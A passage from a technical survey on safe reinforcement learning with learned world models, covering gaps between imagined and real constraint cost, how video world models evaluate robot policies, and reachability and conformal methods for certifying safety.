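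SPOWL keeps its costs low partly by using its world model selectively. At each step, it plans three steps ahead and also asks its trained policy for an action. It follows the plan only if its critics predict that the plan will earn at least as much reward as the policy's action and incur no more cost. This protects the agent from bad plans as long as the cost estimates are accurate, so Latyshev and colleagues examined ways to combine estimates from five cost critics.

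TD-MPC2 takes the lower of two randomly chosen estimates of future reward, which is cautious because critics tend to overestimate reward. But when Latyshev and colleagues trained the cost critics toward the minimum of their estimates, the critics underestimated cost and the agent committed dangerous violations. Training toward the maximum made the critics overestimate cost, and the agent performed its task worse. SPOWL uses the average, which avoided both problems.

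They also varied the estimate that the policy uses during training. The maximum was generally safer than the average, but on PointGoal2 and PointPush1 it reduced reward without reducing cost. A single critic did worse than five, and using more than five did not significantly improve results.

Fixed cost limits on short plans were also either too loose or too strict. If each three-step plan may include one violation, a 200-step episode can accumulate about 70. Limits far below 1 kept the robot safer but greatly reduced its reward. SPOWL instead requires a plan's predicted cost to be no higher than the average for trajectories its policy would produce. This limit adapts as the policy improves, but early in training an unsafe plan can meet it if the policy is equally unsafe. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that SPOWL may violate constraints in the initial phase.

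Huang and colleagues found that SafeDreamer's ability to reduce cost depended heavily on training the world model to reconstruct its observations, but when Latyshev and colleagues added reconstruction to SPOWL, costs did not improve and rewards fell. The different inputs may explain these results. SafeDreamer compresses camera images into a small internal state that could easily lose information about a hazard, while SPOWL receives the distances to hazards directly.

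Gao and colleagues tested MICE, their correction for underestimated cost, on four navigation tasks and four velocity tasks from the benchmark. They used a cost limit of 25 and trained each agent six times for ten million steps. MICE had fewer violations than the other algorithms at similar reward, and on the velocity tasks it stayed within the limit throughout training. Its critics' error came close to zero. On one velocity task, a standard algorithm earned more reward than MICE, but only by exceeding the limit.

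MICE has no world model. It compares the critic's estimates with the costs that the current policy actually incurs and adjusts the extra cost near unsafe states accordingly. If the costs were imagined by a world model instead, this correction would only bring the critic closer to that model's predictions, including its errors.

### Measuring the gap between imagined and real cost

The results so far are costs measured on real steps. In October 2026, Shmueli and Shperberg also measured the gap between imagined and real costs for the 18 training runs whose logs recorded the exact length of every episode. Three runs were StarCraft battles of eight units against eight, and the other 15 were of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with a speed limit. For the last tenth of each run, they compared the average cost per imagined step with the average cost per real step, and scaled both to the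 14 steps of a rollout.

The world model underestimated the cost in 17 of the 18 runs. In the other run, the real cost was almost zero, so there was little to underestimate. With CA-MAMBA's usual rule for setting the Lagrange multiplier, the predicted cost was a third too low in the StarCraft battle (0.73 instead of 1.08) and 35% too low for HalfCheetah at a cost limit of 25.

The HalfCheetah average is less reliable than it looks because the shortfalls in the three runs were 68%, 23% and 4%, which imply very different safety margins. To keep the real cost at or below 25, the imagined cost would have to be at most 8 in the first run and 24 in the third. An engineer therefore can't correct the world model by multiplying its predictions by a fixed factor without first measuring the policy's real cost, which would make the correction unnecessary.

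The gap was even larger when Shmueli and Shperberg started the multiplier at 1 instead of near zero. Scaled to a full episode of 1,000 steps, the imagined cost was about 7 and the real cost about 21. Both are below the limit of 25, but with a limit of 15, the policy would have passed in the world model and failed in the simulator.

Their logs also give some indication of where the error comes from. In the StarCraft battle, the cost predictor's average error on recorded steps was less than 1% of the real cost, although Shmueli and Shperberg did not measure how often it predicts the steps on which a unit is lost. The predicted next states had a larger bias. By the cost critic's estimates, they tended to lead to fewer later losses than the real next states. For HalfCheetah, the errors they could measure on recorded steps added up to about a tenth of the gap, so most of the gap remains unexplained.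 The method is also limited because it assumes that cost is spread evenly over an episode and starts its imagined rollouts from states that earlier policies visited.

A multiplier set from imagined cost should therefore be too low. In the StarCraft battle, the effect on losses was unclear (2.49 units with imagined cost, 2.05 with real cost). The effect was clearer in HalfCheetah at a limit of 25. Runs using imagined cost averaged a cost of 87, and only one of the three ended within the limit. Runs using real cost averaged 17, and a later set of three averaged 10. At a tighter limit of 5, the averages were 29 with imagined cost and 18 with real cost, but two of the three runs using imagined cost met the limit, compared with one using real cost. Three runs per setting are too few to be conclusive.

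Underestimated costs can still be useful for training. When Shmueli and Shperberg fixed the multiplier at 1, all six HalfCheetah runs ended within the limit of 5, with about the same reward as before. With the multiplier at 0, costs exceeded 400. Training can succeed as long as the model ranks actions correctly, but verification also depends on the size of the error.

Meeting limits was hard with or without a world model. Shmueli and Shperberg tested algorithms on 12 StarCraft battles, each with a limit of zero losses and again with a higher limit. After 100,000 steps, CA-MAMBA, which uses a world model, met five of the 12 higher limits and none of the zero limits. The stronger of two algorithms without a world model needed a million steps to meet five higher limits, and met eight after five million. It also met the zero limit in one easy battle, which no other method did.

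On the three running tasks, CA-MAMBA met the usual cost limit of 25 after a million steps, but with its standard settings it exceeded all three tighter limits. Learning from fewer steps also didn't make training safer. On one Ant task, its episodes exceeded the limit by a total of about 14,500 during the first million steps, while MACPO's excess was close to zero.

### SafeDojo and robot arms

*SafeDojo* trains robot arms inside a world model that generates video, and its predictions are much harder to check than predictions of a few sensor readings. The benchmark, SafeLIBERO, has 16 simulated tasks in which an arm must handle objects without touching an obstacle. The obstacle is near the target object at Level I, and farther away but in the arm's path at Level II. *SafeDojo* trains only on Level I. Its world model and cost predictor learn from 1,500 recorded attempts for each group of four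 tasks, and half of these attempts include collisions. Using this many collisions avoids the shortage of unsafe examples in carefully collected data, but they all come from a simulator.

The main score is the safe success rate, the share of episodes in which the arm completes its task without a collision. An arm that doesn't move scores zero, which avoids the problem with SafeDreamer's results. At Level I, SafeDojo reached 53.25%, compared with 45% for SafeVLA, the best alternative, which has no world model. At Level II, where the obstacles moved to places not used in training, the advantage from training in the world model almost disappeared, with SafeDojo at 49.62% and SafeVLA at 49.50%. On a real robot, SafeDojo had a safe success rate of 70% over five tasks, the highest of the methods tested, though the number of trials was modest.

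SafeDojo's policy looked much safer in imagined rollouts than in these scores. Its cost predictor estimates the probability of contact at each step, and training limits the average of the 16 highest estimates in a rollout to 0.2. The selected policy averaged 0.101, about half the limit. In the simulator, however, SafeDojo completed 64.5% of Level I episodes but only 53.25% without a collision, so at least 11% of episodes included a collision. *SafeDojo* states that meeting the limit on predicted cost does not establish that the policy meets its safety constraint in deployment.

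The cost predictor itself did well on separate test data. Given one step with contact and one without, it assigned the higher probability to the step with contact in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the task group. But this score only measures whether the predictor ranks steps correctly, not whether its probabilities are too low.

SafeDojo also tested how much generated future states help predict reward and cost. On one task, predictions from the current state and the proposed actions gave a safe success rate of 48%. Using only the generated future states gave 36%. Using both gave 50%, but the arm completed the task slightly less often. The paper suggests that accumulated prediction errors made these future states unreliable.

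### Planning from recorded data

Younger's experiments, published in November 2026, use a world model that learns only from recorded data. The agent gets no further experience before deployment, so the model cannot correct wrong predictions about actions missing from that data.

Most planners for such models draw many random action sequences and reject or penalize those that look unsafe. Younger starts from the best of a smaller random sample and improves it repeatedly. Each time, the planner replaces the curved functions in the neural networks with straight-line approximations near the current plan and solves the simpler problem exactly. It also uses a network that estimates the distance to the nearest hazard. In each step of the plan, the robot may cover at most 5% of its remaining distance to a safety buffer. If it is 1 meter outside the buffer, it must still be at least 0.95 meters outside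 after the next step.

In the main comparison on PointGoal1 and PointGoal2, this planner had fewer violations than two standard planners that drew 128 times as many samples in the same computing time, but the difference was not statistically significant. Younger found that the starting plan mattered, since the method was much less safe without the random sample.

The planner can also report whether its plan meets every safety constraint in the model and whether small changes could improve it. A planner based on random samples can't do this, because it may have missed the safe plans. The report helps an engineer tell whether the search failed or the model contains no safe plan nearby. However, it gives no information about model error, and Younger notes that the planner enforces safety in the learned model rather than in the environment. If the distance network places a hazard half a meter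 too far away, the planner can certify a plan that passes through it.

### A simulator in place of the real world

Apart from SafeDojo's trials on a physical arm, the "real" costs in these experiments come from simulators. This makes the comparison between imagined and real cost unusually favorable to the world model, because its training data and its test come from the same program, with the same physics, sensors and rules for placing hazards. A gap of a third therefore comes from learning alone and doesn't include the effects of anything missing from the simulator, such as worn tires, a dirty lens or a child who runs toward the robot.

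The number of test episodes limits the conclusions even within the simulator. Ten episodes without a violation are still consistent with violations in up to 26% of episodes, and therefore with an average cost of about 260, ten times the usual limit. A policy would reach that average only with the very unusual pattern of violating the constraint at every step of those episodes and never in the others. A robot that occasionally gets stuck inside a hazard would behave in much this way.

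Longer tests would take little compute compared with training. SPOWL's five million training steps equal 5,000 episodes, and 2,995 test episodes without a violation would rule out a violation rate above 0.1% in the simulator. Gao and colleagues already averaged 1,000 episodes to check their critics' estimates, which shows that tests of this size are practical. Few policies in these benchmarks would finish such a test without a violation, though, since even SPOWL had an average cost above zero on all seven tasks.

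Benchmarks are more conclusive when a method fails than when it succeeds. After 100,000 steps in StarCraft, CA-MAMBA exceeded seven of its 12 higher limits, even though its world model had learned from the same game it was tested in. Concluding that those policies exceeded their limits requires no assumption about the world outside the benchmark.

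## Comparing world-model predictions with trials on real robots and cars

Trials on physical machines are a harder test of a world model than simulated benchmarks, because they involve friction, clutter and lighting that no programmer specified. Several groups have compared world-model predictions with real trials, mostly for robot arms that follow written instructions. They usually measure how often the robot completes its task rather than how often it does harm, which is what a cost limit restricts.

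The main attraction of testing policies in a world model is that it takes less human work. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which 2,500 real trials took 100 hours of human work. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) ran 4,186 imagined trials of 30 seconds each in about 100 hours of computing on one high-end processor, or 86 seconds per trial, and nobody had to reset the objects between trials.

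### From a first image to a score

The world models in these studies generate video. According to Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Video World Models*, the best current ones generally use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture emerges. Developers take a general video generator and train it further on robot recordings, so that its predictions depend on the robot's actions. RoboWorld then evaluates a policy as follows:

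1. The policy receives a written instruction and the first camera images from a real trial.
2. It chooses an action.
3. The world model generates the next images from the earlier ones and the action.
4. The policy receives the generated images and chooses its next action, and the loop continues for 30 seconds.
5. A judge scores the resulting video. RoboWorld uses GPT-4o, a model that accepts images and text, and asks it to rate progress on the task from 0 to 5.

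A failure in the video can be the fault of the policy or of the world model. If the policy picks up the right object and the model then makes it vanish, pass/fail scoring would count this against the policy. Jeon and colleagues tell the judge to look for such faults in the wrist camera's view, and to give credit for the progress visible from the fixed cameras before the fault. This is fairer to the policy, but it wouldn't work for measuring constraint cost. If the video breaks down after 20 of its 30 seconds, nobody knows whether the robot would have hit anything in the last ten, and counting those seconds as harmless makes the policy look safer.

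Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Persistent Robot World Models* why the video breaks down. During training, the model predicts a few frames from real earlier frames. In the loop, it continues from its own frames, which have small flaws that were absent from its training data, so errors build up with each prediction. In one example, a bowl turns into a shapeless blob within seconds. More training on real frames would not help because they don't contain the model's mistakes, so the researchers trained it on its own rollouts, comparing 16 possible continuations with the real recording each time. The retrained model was closer to the recording in about 98% of test comparisons.

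Training on generated frames can introduce another error. Jeon and colleagues found that models trained this way produced plausible videos but followed the robot's actions less closely. If the generated gripper is 2 centimeters too far left, the recorded next frame no longer shows what the action would do from there, but the model is still trained to predict it. RoboWorld limits the problem by mixing slightly flawed frames with real ones. For safety, an error in following actions is worse than a blurred picture, because a sharp video could show the arm passing 5 centimeters from a hand that the real arm would touch. Ma and colleagues compared seven video models on eight tasks and found that faithfulness to actions over long rollouts mattered more to a good evaluator than short-term visual realism.

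### Correlations with real success rates

The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation, r, which equals 1 when the predicted and real values lie on a rising straight line. Jeon and colleagues used RoboWorld to score eight policies from starting images in RoboArena, a benchmark of trials on real robot arms with a public leaderboard. These scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the leaderboard, and the correlation rose as the researchers added trials.

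Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, evaluated six RoboArena policies with a world model called HF-WM, using the same 90 sessions for each policy (540 evaluations in total). The predicted and real success rates correlated at 0.983. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, tested tasks that depend more on fine motor skill, such as stacking blocks and folding a towel. They ran 18 policies 20 times each on a real robot and 50 times each in the world model, and obtained a correlation of 0.877.

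*DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported the size of the errors, which matters more for verification. It compared predictions with results from a physics simulator, not real robots, using four policies on three two-armed tasks, each in an easy and a hard version. The average error in the predicted success rate was 7.1 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for a baseline model.

| World model | Policies | Trials | Reference | Agreement |
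|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboWorld | 8 | 4,186 imagined | Real robots | r = 0.989 |
| HF-WM | 6 | 90 sessions per policy | Real robots | r = 0.983 |
| PlayWorld | 18 | 20 real and 50 imagined per policy | Real robot | r = 0.877 |
| DreamTrue | 4 | 240 | Physics simulator | Average error of 7.1 points |

A policy that succeeds in 10 of 20 real trials could have a true success rate anywhere from 27% to 73%, at 95% confidence. Some of the disagreement between predictions and trials therefore comes from sampling error in the real trials, so PlayWorld's lower correlation doesn't show that it is a worse model.

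HF-WM also had an easier task than RoboWorld in one respect, because it received each policy's whole sequence of actions in advance and the policy did not have to respond to generated images. DreamTrue also predicts the outcome of action sequences supplied in advance. If the actions come from the real session, they can reveal the result. For example, an arm that closes its gripper, stops and goes back for a second attempt probably missed the first time. Engineers have no such recording for a policy that has never run on the robot.

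Averaging over many tasks raises the correlation too, because errors on different tasks partly cancel. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026) instead compared success rates for each combination of three policies and 17 tasks, and its standard world model reached a correlation of only 0.51. An engineer who wants to know whether a robot can safely handle knives needs this finer comparison, since an average over 17 tasks could hide a bad error on one.

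They also varied the number of steps in which the model removes noise from each image. Fewer steps save computing time, but when they cut the number from ten to two, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.21. Two other models whose image compression had been trained only to reproduce pictures did equally badly. Models whose compressed images were also trained to be easy to predict held up much better, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51 at two steps. (Each figure comes from a single trained model and has a standard error of 0.07 to 0.10, so small differences between them mean little.)

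A drop of this size makes the model more likely to rank two policies in the wrong order. If the predicted and real rates were jointly normal, the model would misorder a random pair of policies with probability arccos(r)/π. This is 33% at a correlation of 0.51 and 43% at 0.21, compared with 50% for guessing. The policies are the same in both tests, so engineers who validate a world model at ten steps can't assume that the result still applies when they run it at two.

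### Successes that did not happen

The most worrying error in these videos is showing a success that would not have occurred in reality. Li and colleagues describe a case in which the gripper misses an object, but the object rises with it anyway. This likely happens because the training data consist mainly of successful demonstrations. Yin and colleagues found that such false successes were the most common fault of models trained on human-collected data. Tu and colleagues found that existing models predicted failed attempts less accurately than successful ones.

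In DreamTrue's comparison, the straight line that best fitted the baseline model's predictions was

predicted success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087

The model overestimates success rates most for the worst policies. It would predict a success rate of about 9% for a policy that never succeeds and 27% for one that succeeds in 20% of trials. For a policy that always succeeds, the error almost disappears.

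This error is likely to affect cost predictions too. If a robot misses a glass and knocks it off the table, but the model shows the gripper lifting it, the model would predict no breakage and so be wrong in exactly the episodes that incur the cost.

Yin and colleagues tried to correct the bias with more varied data. They let a robot play with objects for up to eight hours at a time without supervision, while a language model that could see the table suggested things to try. This produced many missed grasps, slips and collisions. A model trained on six hours of robot play predicted successful attempts about as well as one trained on six hours of human demonstrations. It predicted missed grasps better, with an error of 0.066 compared with 0.080 for the model trained on demonstrations, on a standard measure of how different two images look.

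But the robot had limits on its joints and workspace during play, to prevent drastic motions while nobody was watching. These limits also kept the most dangerous events out of the data. A model trained on such play can learn how a block slips out of a gripper, but little about what happens when the arm hits something at full speed.

Tu et al. and Li et al. altered recorded actions instead of collecting new failures. For example, they changed the actions so that the gripper would miss, then used the world model to generate the outcome. No real video of that outcome existed, so other models scored the result for physical plausibility, and training favored the higher-scoring predictions. In DreamTrue's test on 160 altered action sequences, human reviewers found faulty interactions in 48% of videos before this training and 6% after.

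Tu and colleagues also found that rewarding plausibility alone tended to produce motion that contradicted the actions, or nearly motionless scenes, which break no law of physics. They needed a second reward for following the actions. Even then, a plausible prediction can be wrong. A glass that survives a hard squeeze and one that cracks may look equally believable, and only data from real glasses can show which to expect. Li and colleagues acknowledge that when the cameras have a limited view, their method may reward a prediction that looks right but is physically wrong.

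False successes do more damage when a policy trains in the model. Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning inside PlayWorld to raise policies' real success rates by up to 65%. The same training inside a model built from demonstrations became unstable because the policy exploited failures that the model did not capture, and the policy's real success rate fell.

World models can also make tasks look harder than they are. In a large study, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) tested eight versions of Google DeepMind's robot policy in a model based on the company's Veo video generator. The model ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. A model that underestimates success can still underestimate harm. For example, if a glass disappears from the video, the task fails but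 the predicted breakage is zero.

### Why correlation does not verify a limit

Suppose a designer allows a safety violation in at most 5% of episodes, and a world model predicts half the true rate for each of four policies.

| Policy | Predicted violation rate | Real violation rate | Model's verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 2% | Pass | Pass |
| B | 2% | 4% | Pass | Pass |
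| C | 3% | 6% | Pass | Fail |
| D | 4% | 8% | Pass | Fail |

All four policies pass, but two of them break the limit, even though the correlation is exactly 1. Pearson's r cannot detect this error because multiplying every prediction by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change r.

Ranking measures have the same weakness. Choromanski et al. and Tu et al. also report the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this metric takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the model ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences across policies. In the example it would be zero, the best possible value, because the model ranks all four policies correctly.

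Conversely, if four policies have real violation rates of 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3%, and the model predicts 2.3, 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0%, r is −1 but every verdict is right.

Correlation depends on how different the policies are as well as on the accuracy of the model. If the real rates have a standard deviation of s and the model adds independent errors with a standard deviation of e, then

r ≈ s / √(s² + e²)

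If a model's predictions have errors of 7 points and the policies' real success rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the correlation between predicted and real rates is about 0.96. If the standard deviation is only 2 points, the same errors give a correlation of 0.27. Researchers often choose policies with a wide range of abilities, as Yin and colleagues did deliberately. But policies that engineers would consider deploying should all have violation rates near zero, so a high correlation in a study of success rates is weak evidence that the model could tell them apart.

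A small error in the predicted success rate can be a large relative error in the failure rate. If a model predicts 99% success when the real rate is 98%, it is off by only one percentage point but predicts half the real failure rate. A robot can also complete its task and still violate a safety constraint, for example by bumping someone while putting a cup in the right place.

In the example with four policies, doubling each prediction would correct every verdict. But the correction factor varied widely across Shmueli and Shperberg's runs with the simulated runner, so engineers would have to measure it again for each policy.

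The existing robot datasets are also too small to settle the question. If a policy's true violation rate is 4%, there is a 44% chance that 20 real trials contain no violations. At that rate, HF-WM's 90 sessions per policy would contain about four violations on average, and four in 90 is compatible with true rates from about 1% to 11%. So even if someone counted the collisions in the real videos, the count would not show whether the policy's true rate was above or below a 5% limit.

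### Looking for unsafe behavior

Besides evaluating task success, Choromanski and colleagues used their world model to search for unsafe behavior, a practice known as red teaming. They had a language model propose an instruction and a scene containing a hazard, such as a knife, a hot object or a person's hand. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to keep only scenarios in which the safe choice depended on both the image and the instruction, and in which something was ambiguous. For example, the robot might be told to pick up "the bottle" when there were several bottles and one was dangerous. They used an image editor to add the hazard to a picture of the robot's table, then used the world model to generate the remaining camera views and run the policy.

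In one imagined trial, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a human hand beside the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. Choromanski and colleagues then recreated these scenes with physical props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

These results are strong but limited. When a predicted harm also occurs on the real robot, it reveals a fault in the policy, which engineers can fix without first proving that the world model is accurate. However, the study gives examples rather than violation rates, and it doesn't report how often the robot acted unsafely in scenes where the model had predicted safe behavior. For a cost limit, those misses are the dangerous errors, and engineers can't find them by recreating only the scenes that the model flagged.

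The main part of the same study is much larger, with more than 1,600 real trials over five tasks, but it scores only success or failure. It is also limited in what it could show about harm, because each imagined episode lasts eight seconds and the model has trouble with contact between the gripper and small objects. In one video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else.

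Researchers would need a different scoring rule to compare predicted and real harm. In the benchmark built by Ma and colleagues, people rate each imagined episode from 0 to 3 by comparing it with the real one. An imagined episode with the correct final outcome can score 2 even if it contains unrealistic collisions. This is reasonable for judging whether a towel ends up folded, but a safety test has to measure the collisions themselves.

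A useful study would run the policy from the same starting scenes in the world model and in the real world, and record whether each run contained a violation. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs of runs, the robot commits 40 violations, and the world model predicts 25 of them plus 10 that don't happen. The model has missed 15 of the 40 violations, even though its predicted rate of 3.5% is close to the real rate of 4%. The scenes would also have to be safe to test. For instance, a padded dummy could replace a person's hand, but it may not move as a person would.

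### Driving and rare events

Testing cars is also difficult because some dangerous events are rare. If a child runs into the road in one of every 10,000 continuations of a scene generated by the world model, an engineer would need about 30,000 ordinary rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and generating video is slow.

*StressDream* (2026) addresses this by steering the world model toward harmful outcomes, in both driving and robot manipulation. A diffusion model's prediction depends on the random noise it starts from, so the same action can lead to many different futures. StressDream searches for a future that would change the policy's evaluation but is still plausible under the model, such as one in which the car ahead brakes suddenly. The search is hard because the noise consists of about a million numbers in the driving model and about 50,000 in the manipulation model,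 and calculating exactly how each number affects the outcome requires working back through every step of noise removal.

Steered rollouts are useful for finding weaknesses, but they can't be counted in a violation rate because the search selects for bad outcomes. If 80 of 100 steered rollouts end in a collision, the car may crash in less than 80% of such situations. Correcting for the selection would give engineers the collision rate in the world model, which may still differ from the rate on the road. The search also relies on the world model to determine which futures are plausible. If the model's training videos contain no lane closed off with cones, it may treat a realistic closure as implausible, and the search will miss it.

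Scene editing also lets engineers test a driving policy on unusual situations by adding hazards to a scene, but they have to think of each hazard first. Choromanski and colleagues cite GAIA-3, a world model from the self-driving company Wayve, as parallel work that combines world modeling and scene editing to evaluate safety.

Companies that operate driverless cars can also compare predictions with events on the road, but ordinary crash statistics are not enough because they describe the whole system, including its sensors, maps and any remote assistance. A low crash rate doesn't show that the world model predicts crashes accurately, since the model may have played no part in preventing them. A crash doesn't show that the model failed unless engineers had simulated that situation beforehand.

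Engineers could test the world model directly by starting it a few seconds before each recorded collision or near miss, running the same version of the driving software, and counting how often the event occurs in the generated futures. They would have to keep these recordings out of the model's training data. They would also need recordings of ordinary driving for comparison, because otherwise a model that predicted a collision every time would get a perfect score.

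## Proofs and statistical certificates computed on a learned model

The tests described so far run a policy from one starting state at a time, while a proof can cover every starting state in a set. Suppose a robot starts at a random position between 1 and 2 meters along a corridor, and its policy crashes only if it starts between 1.5000 and 1.5001 meters. A thousand random rollouts have a 90% chance of missing the fault. An attempt to prove that the robot is safe wherever it starts in that range would fail, because the claim is false.

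Like a rollout, a proof computed on a learned model applies only to that model. The methods below differ mainly in how they extend the result to the real machine.

### Computing a reachable set

The reachable set is the set of all states a system can enter from given starting states under a given policy and model. If it contains no unsafe states, the policy is safe in that model from all of those starting states. For neural networks, the exact set is usually too complicated to compute, so verification tools compute a simpler set that contains it, called an over-approximation. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, the policy is proven safe in the model. If it does contain some, the policy may still be safe, because those states may lie outside the exact reachable set.

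In a small example, x is a robot's position in meters, and there is a wall at −0.5. The policy network has a single neuron, which computes the action a = −0.5 × max(0, x). The learned dynamics network predicts the next position as x + a. The robot starts anywhere between 1 and 2. The simplest verifier tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity:

1. In the first step, the action lies between −1 and −0.5. Adding the two lowest values and the two highest values puts the next position between 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.
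2. In the second step, positions between 0 and 1.5 give actions between −0.75 and 0. The next position therefore lies between 0 − 0.75 = −0.75 and 1.5 + 0 = 1.5.

In fact the robot simply halves its position at each step.

| Step | Exact reachable set | Verifier's set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.75 to 1.5 |

After two steps, the verifier's set is nine times as wide as the exact one and extends past the wall, although the robot never comes within 0.75 meters of the wall. The set is too wide because the verifier combines position 1 with action −1, which the policy takes only at position 2. The second step then starts from a set that is already too large. Manganaris and colleagues describe this compounding as a major problem of the early tools.

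One remedy is to split the starting set. If the verifier handles ten pieces separately, each 0.1 meters wide, every computed position after two steps lies between 0.15 and 0.60, which proves that the robot avoids the wall. But a system with seven state variables, each split into ten pieces, has ten million boxes to check. Another remedy is to keep a formula that links each later state to the starting state, as Taylor models do with a polynomial and a small error interval. In the example, the polynomial for the first step is 0.5x and the computed set is exact.

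According to Manganaris and colleagues, methods that propagate sets this way have succeeded mostly on small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars, and depend on highly accurate deterministic models. (Proofs about aircraft networks also concern small networks.) Work on verifying transformers and diffusion models, which many current robot policies use, has only begun.

### VELM: proving a simpler controller safe

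Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, avoid most of the difficulty by replacing both networks with something simpler. Their method, VELM, protects an agent while it learns:

1. The agent collects transitions from the real environment. Its first policy runs without protection.
2. A search program fits a formula to the transitions, built from arithmetic, sines and cosines.
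3. VELM adds an error band to the formula, just wide enough to contain every error in the data. The model then predicts a range of next states.
4. A neural policy trains in this model. VELM also fits a linear controller, with different coefficients at each time step, that imitates the neural policy and passes verification.
5. A tool called Flow* computes the linear controller's reachable set for the whole task and checks that it is safe.
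6. The neural policy then acts in the real environment behind a shield. The shield allows an action if the whole predicted range of next states lies inside the verified set. Otherwise the linear controller acts.

The proof therefore covers the linear controller, and the shield keeps the neural policy within the states that the proof covers. If the error band always contains the true next state, the shielded agent never enters an unsafe state. If the band misses with probability at most δ at each step, the agent is still safe at step t with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. Guaranteeing a 99% probability of safety at step 200 requires a δ of about 0.00005, or one miss in 20,000 steps.

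That miss rate has to hold for every state and action, including those the agent has never tried. VELM's band comes from the largest error in the data so far, so it is no evidence about errors in unfamiliar states. Wang and Zhu fit a new model only after a real transition has fallen outside the band.

The VELM experiments covered ten simulated tasks, with five training runs each. VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE, an earlier shield that simplifies a neural model and looks only five steps ahead. VELM's first policy ran without a shield, and after that violations were close to zero. Its shield also intervened less often than SPICE's, in 12% of steps compared with 81% on a pole-balancing task. On the hardest task, a molecular network with seven state variables, VELM's shield intervened in 49% of steps, which reduced the reward. Building the shields for this task took 808 seconds,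 compared with 10 to 437 seconds for the others.

These results depend on dynamics that a short formula can describe. This requirement is reasonable for a pole on a cart, but nobody knows a short formula that predicts the next camera image in a kitchen.

### Conformal prediction

VELM measures its model's errors on the same data that it used to fit the formula, so the band may be too narrow for new data. Conformal prediction sets the band from separate data and works with any model, including a neural network. For a robot's position 30 steps ahead, it works as follows:

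1. Fix the policy and the model.
2. Run the policy in the real environment from n new random starting states. For each run, record the distance between the predicted and actual positions. These are the calibration errors.
3. Choose a permitted miss rate α and sort the errors from smallest to largest. Let q be the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new run, predict that the robot will be within q of the model's prediction.

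With 999 calibration errors and a miss rate of 5%, the rank is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950, so q is the 950th smallest error. If that error is 0.12 meters, the band extends 0.12 meters each way. If the new run comes from the same distribution as the other 999, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 950 smallest.

This guarantee covers a single time step, but a robot has to be safe throughout the run. A union bound divides the permitted risk among the steps, because the chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the chances at each step. Dividing 5% evenly over 100 steps leaves 0.05% per step. The rank (n + 1) × 0.9995, rounded up, can't be larger than the number of calibration runs, n, so n must be at least 1,999. With exactly 1,999 runs, the band at each step has to be as wide as the largest error recorded at that step.

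A method that needs fewer runs gives each run one score, such as its largest error over all 100 steps, and applies the 5% to that score. Nineteen runs are then enough to produce a band, though the run with the largest score determines its width. Errors usually grow over a run, so practical versions weight the steps differently and choose the weights using a separate set of runs.

### ReCORS

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReCORS, which uses a learned model to predict a single path from each starting state and puts conformal bands around that path to form a tube. If the predicted position at some step is 0.50 meters from an obstacle and the band extends 0.12 meters around it, the robot should be at least 0.38 meters from the obstacle. A run passes if its whole tube avoids unsafe states.

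The bands come from errors over whole runs, so ReCORS doesn't have to pass a growing set through the networks at each step, which helps it handle larger systems. But it checks only a sample of starting states, and uses statistics to cover the rest. If a fraction v of N sampled starting states passes, the theorem gives

P(safe throughout) ≥ [v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))] × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

The square root allows for the limited number of starting states, and δ is the chance that this allowance is too small. The experiments use N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Even if every starting state passes, the result is (1 − 0.03) × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%, so the certificate cannot rule out violations in about one run in six.

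The 1,000 calibration runs are trials of the finished policy, so counting their violations bounds the violation rate without a model. If no run contained a violation, the count would rule out rates above 0.3% with 95% confidence. The bound would be as weak as 17% only if about 150 runs contained violations. The model therefore adds little to certifying a single finished policy. It is more useful for identifying risky starting states and for training, where ReCORS adjusts the policy to keep the tubes away from unsafe states.

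The theorem also requires the miss rate to be at most α for every starting state, but conformal prediction guarantees this only on average. A 10% miss rate could mean that the band always fails for one starting state in ten, perhaps those closest to an obstacle. Adding the two risks, instead of multiplying the two probabilities of safety, avoids the stronger assumption. At best, 97% of starting states pass and the band misses on 10% of runs, which leaves about 87%.

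Ma, Kantaros and colleagues tested ReCORS in seven simulated settings, with between 3 and 72 observed variables. On the pole-balancing task, none of the standard algorithms had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, while ReCORS kept a high one for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds at 0.05 seconds per step. On the drone tasks, two of the standard algorithms had guarantees about as long as those of ReCORS, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost still. ReCORS assumes that the agent observes the full state, and its developers consider this the most important assumption to remove.

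An 83% guarantee is also weak for a cost limit. If it held for 1,000 steps with a cost of up to 1 per step, it would bound the average total cost at about 170, nearly seven times the usual limit of 25.

### When the calibration data no longer apply

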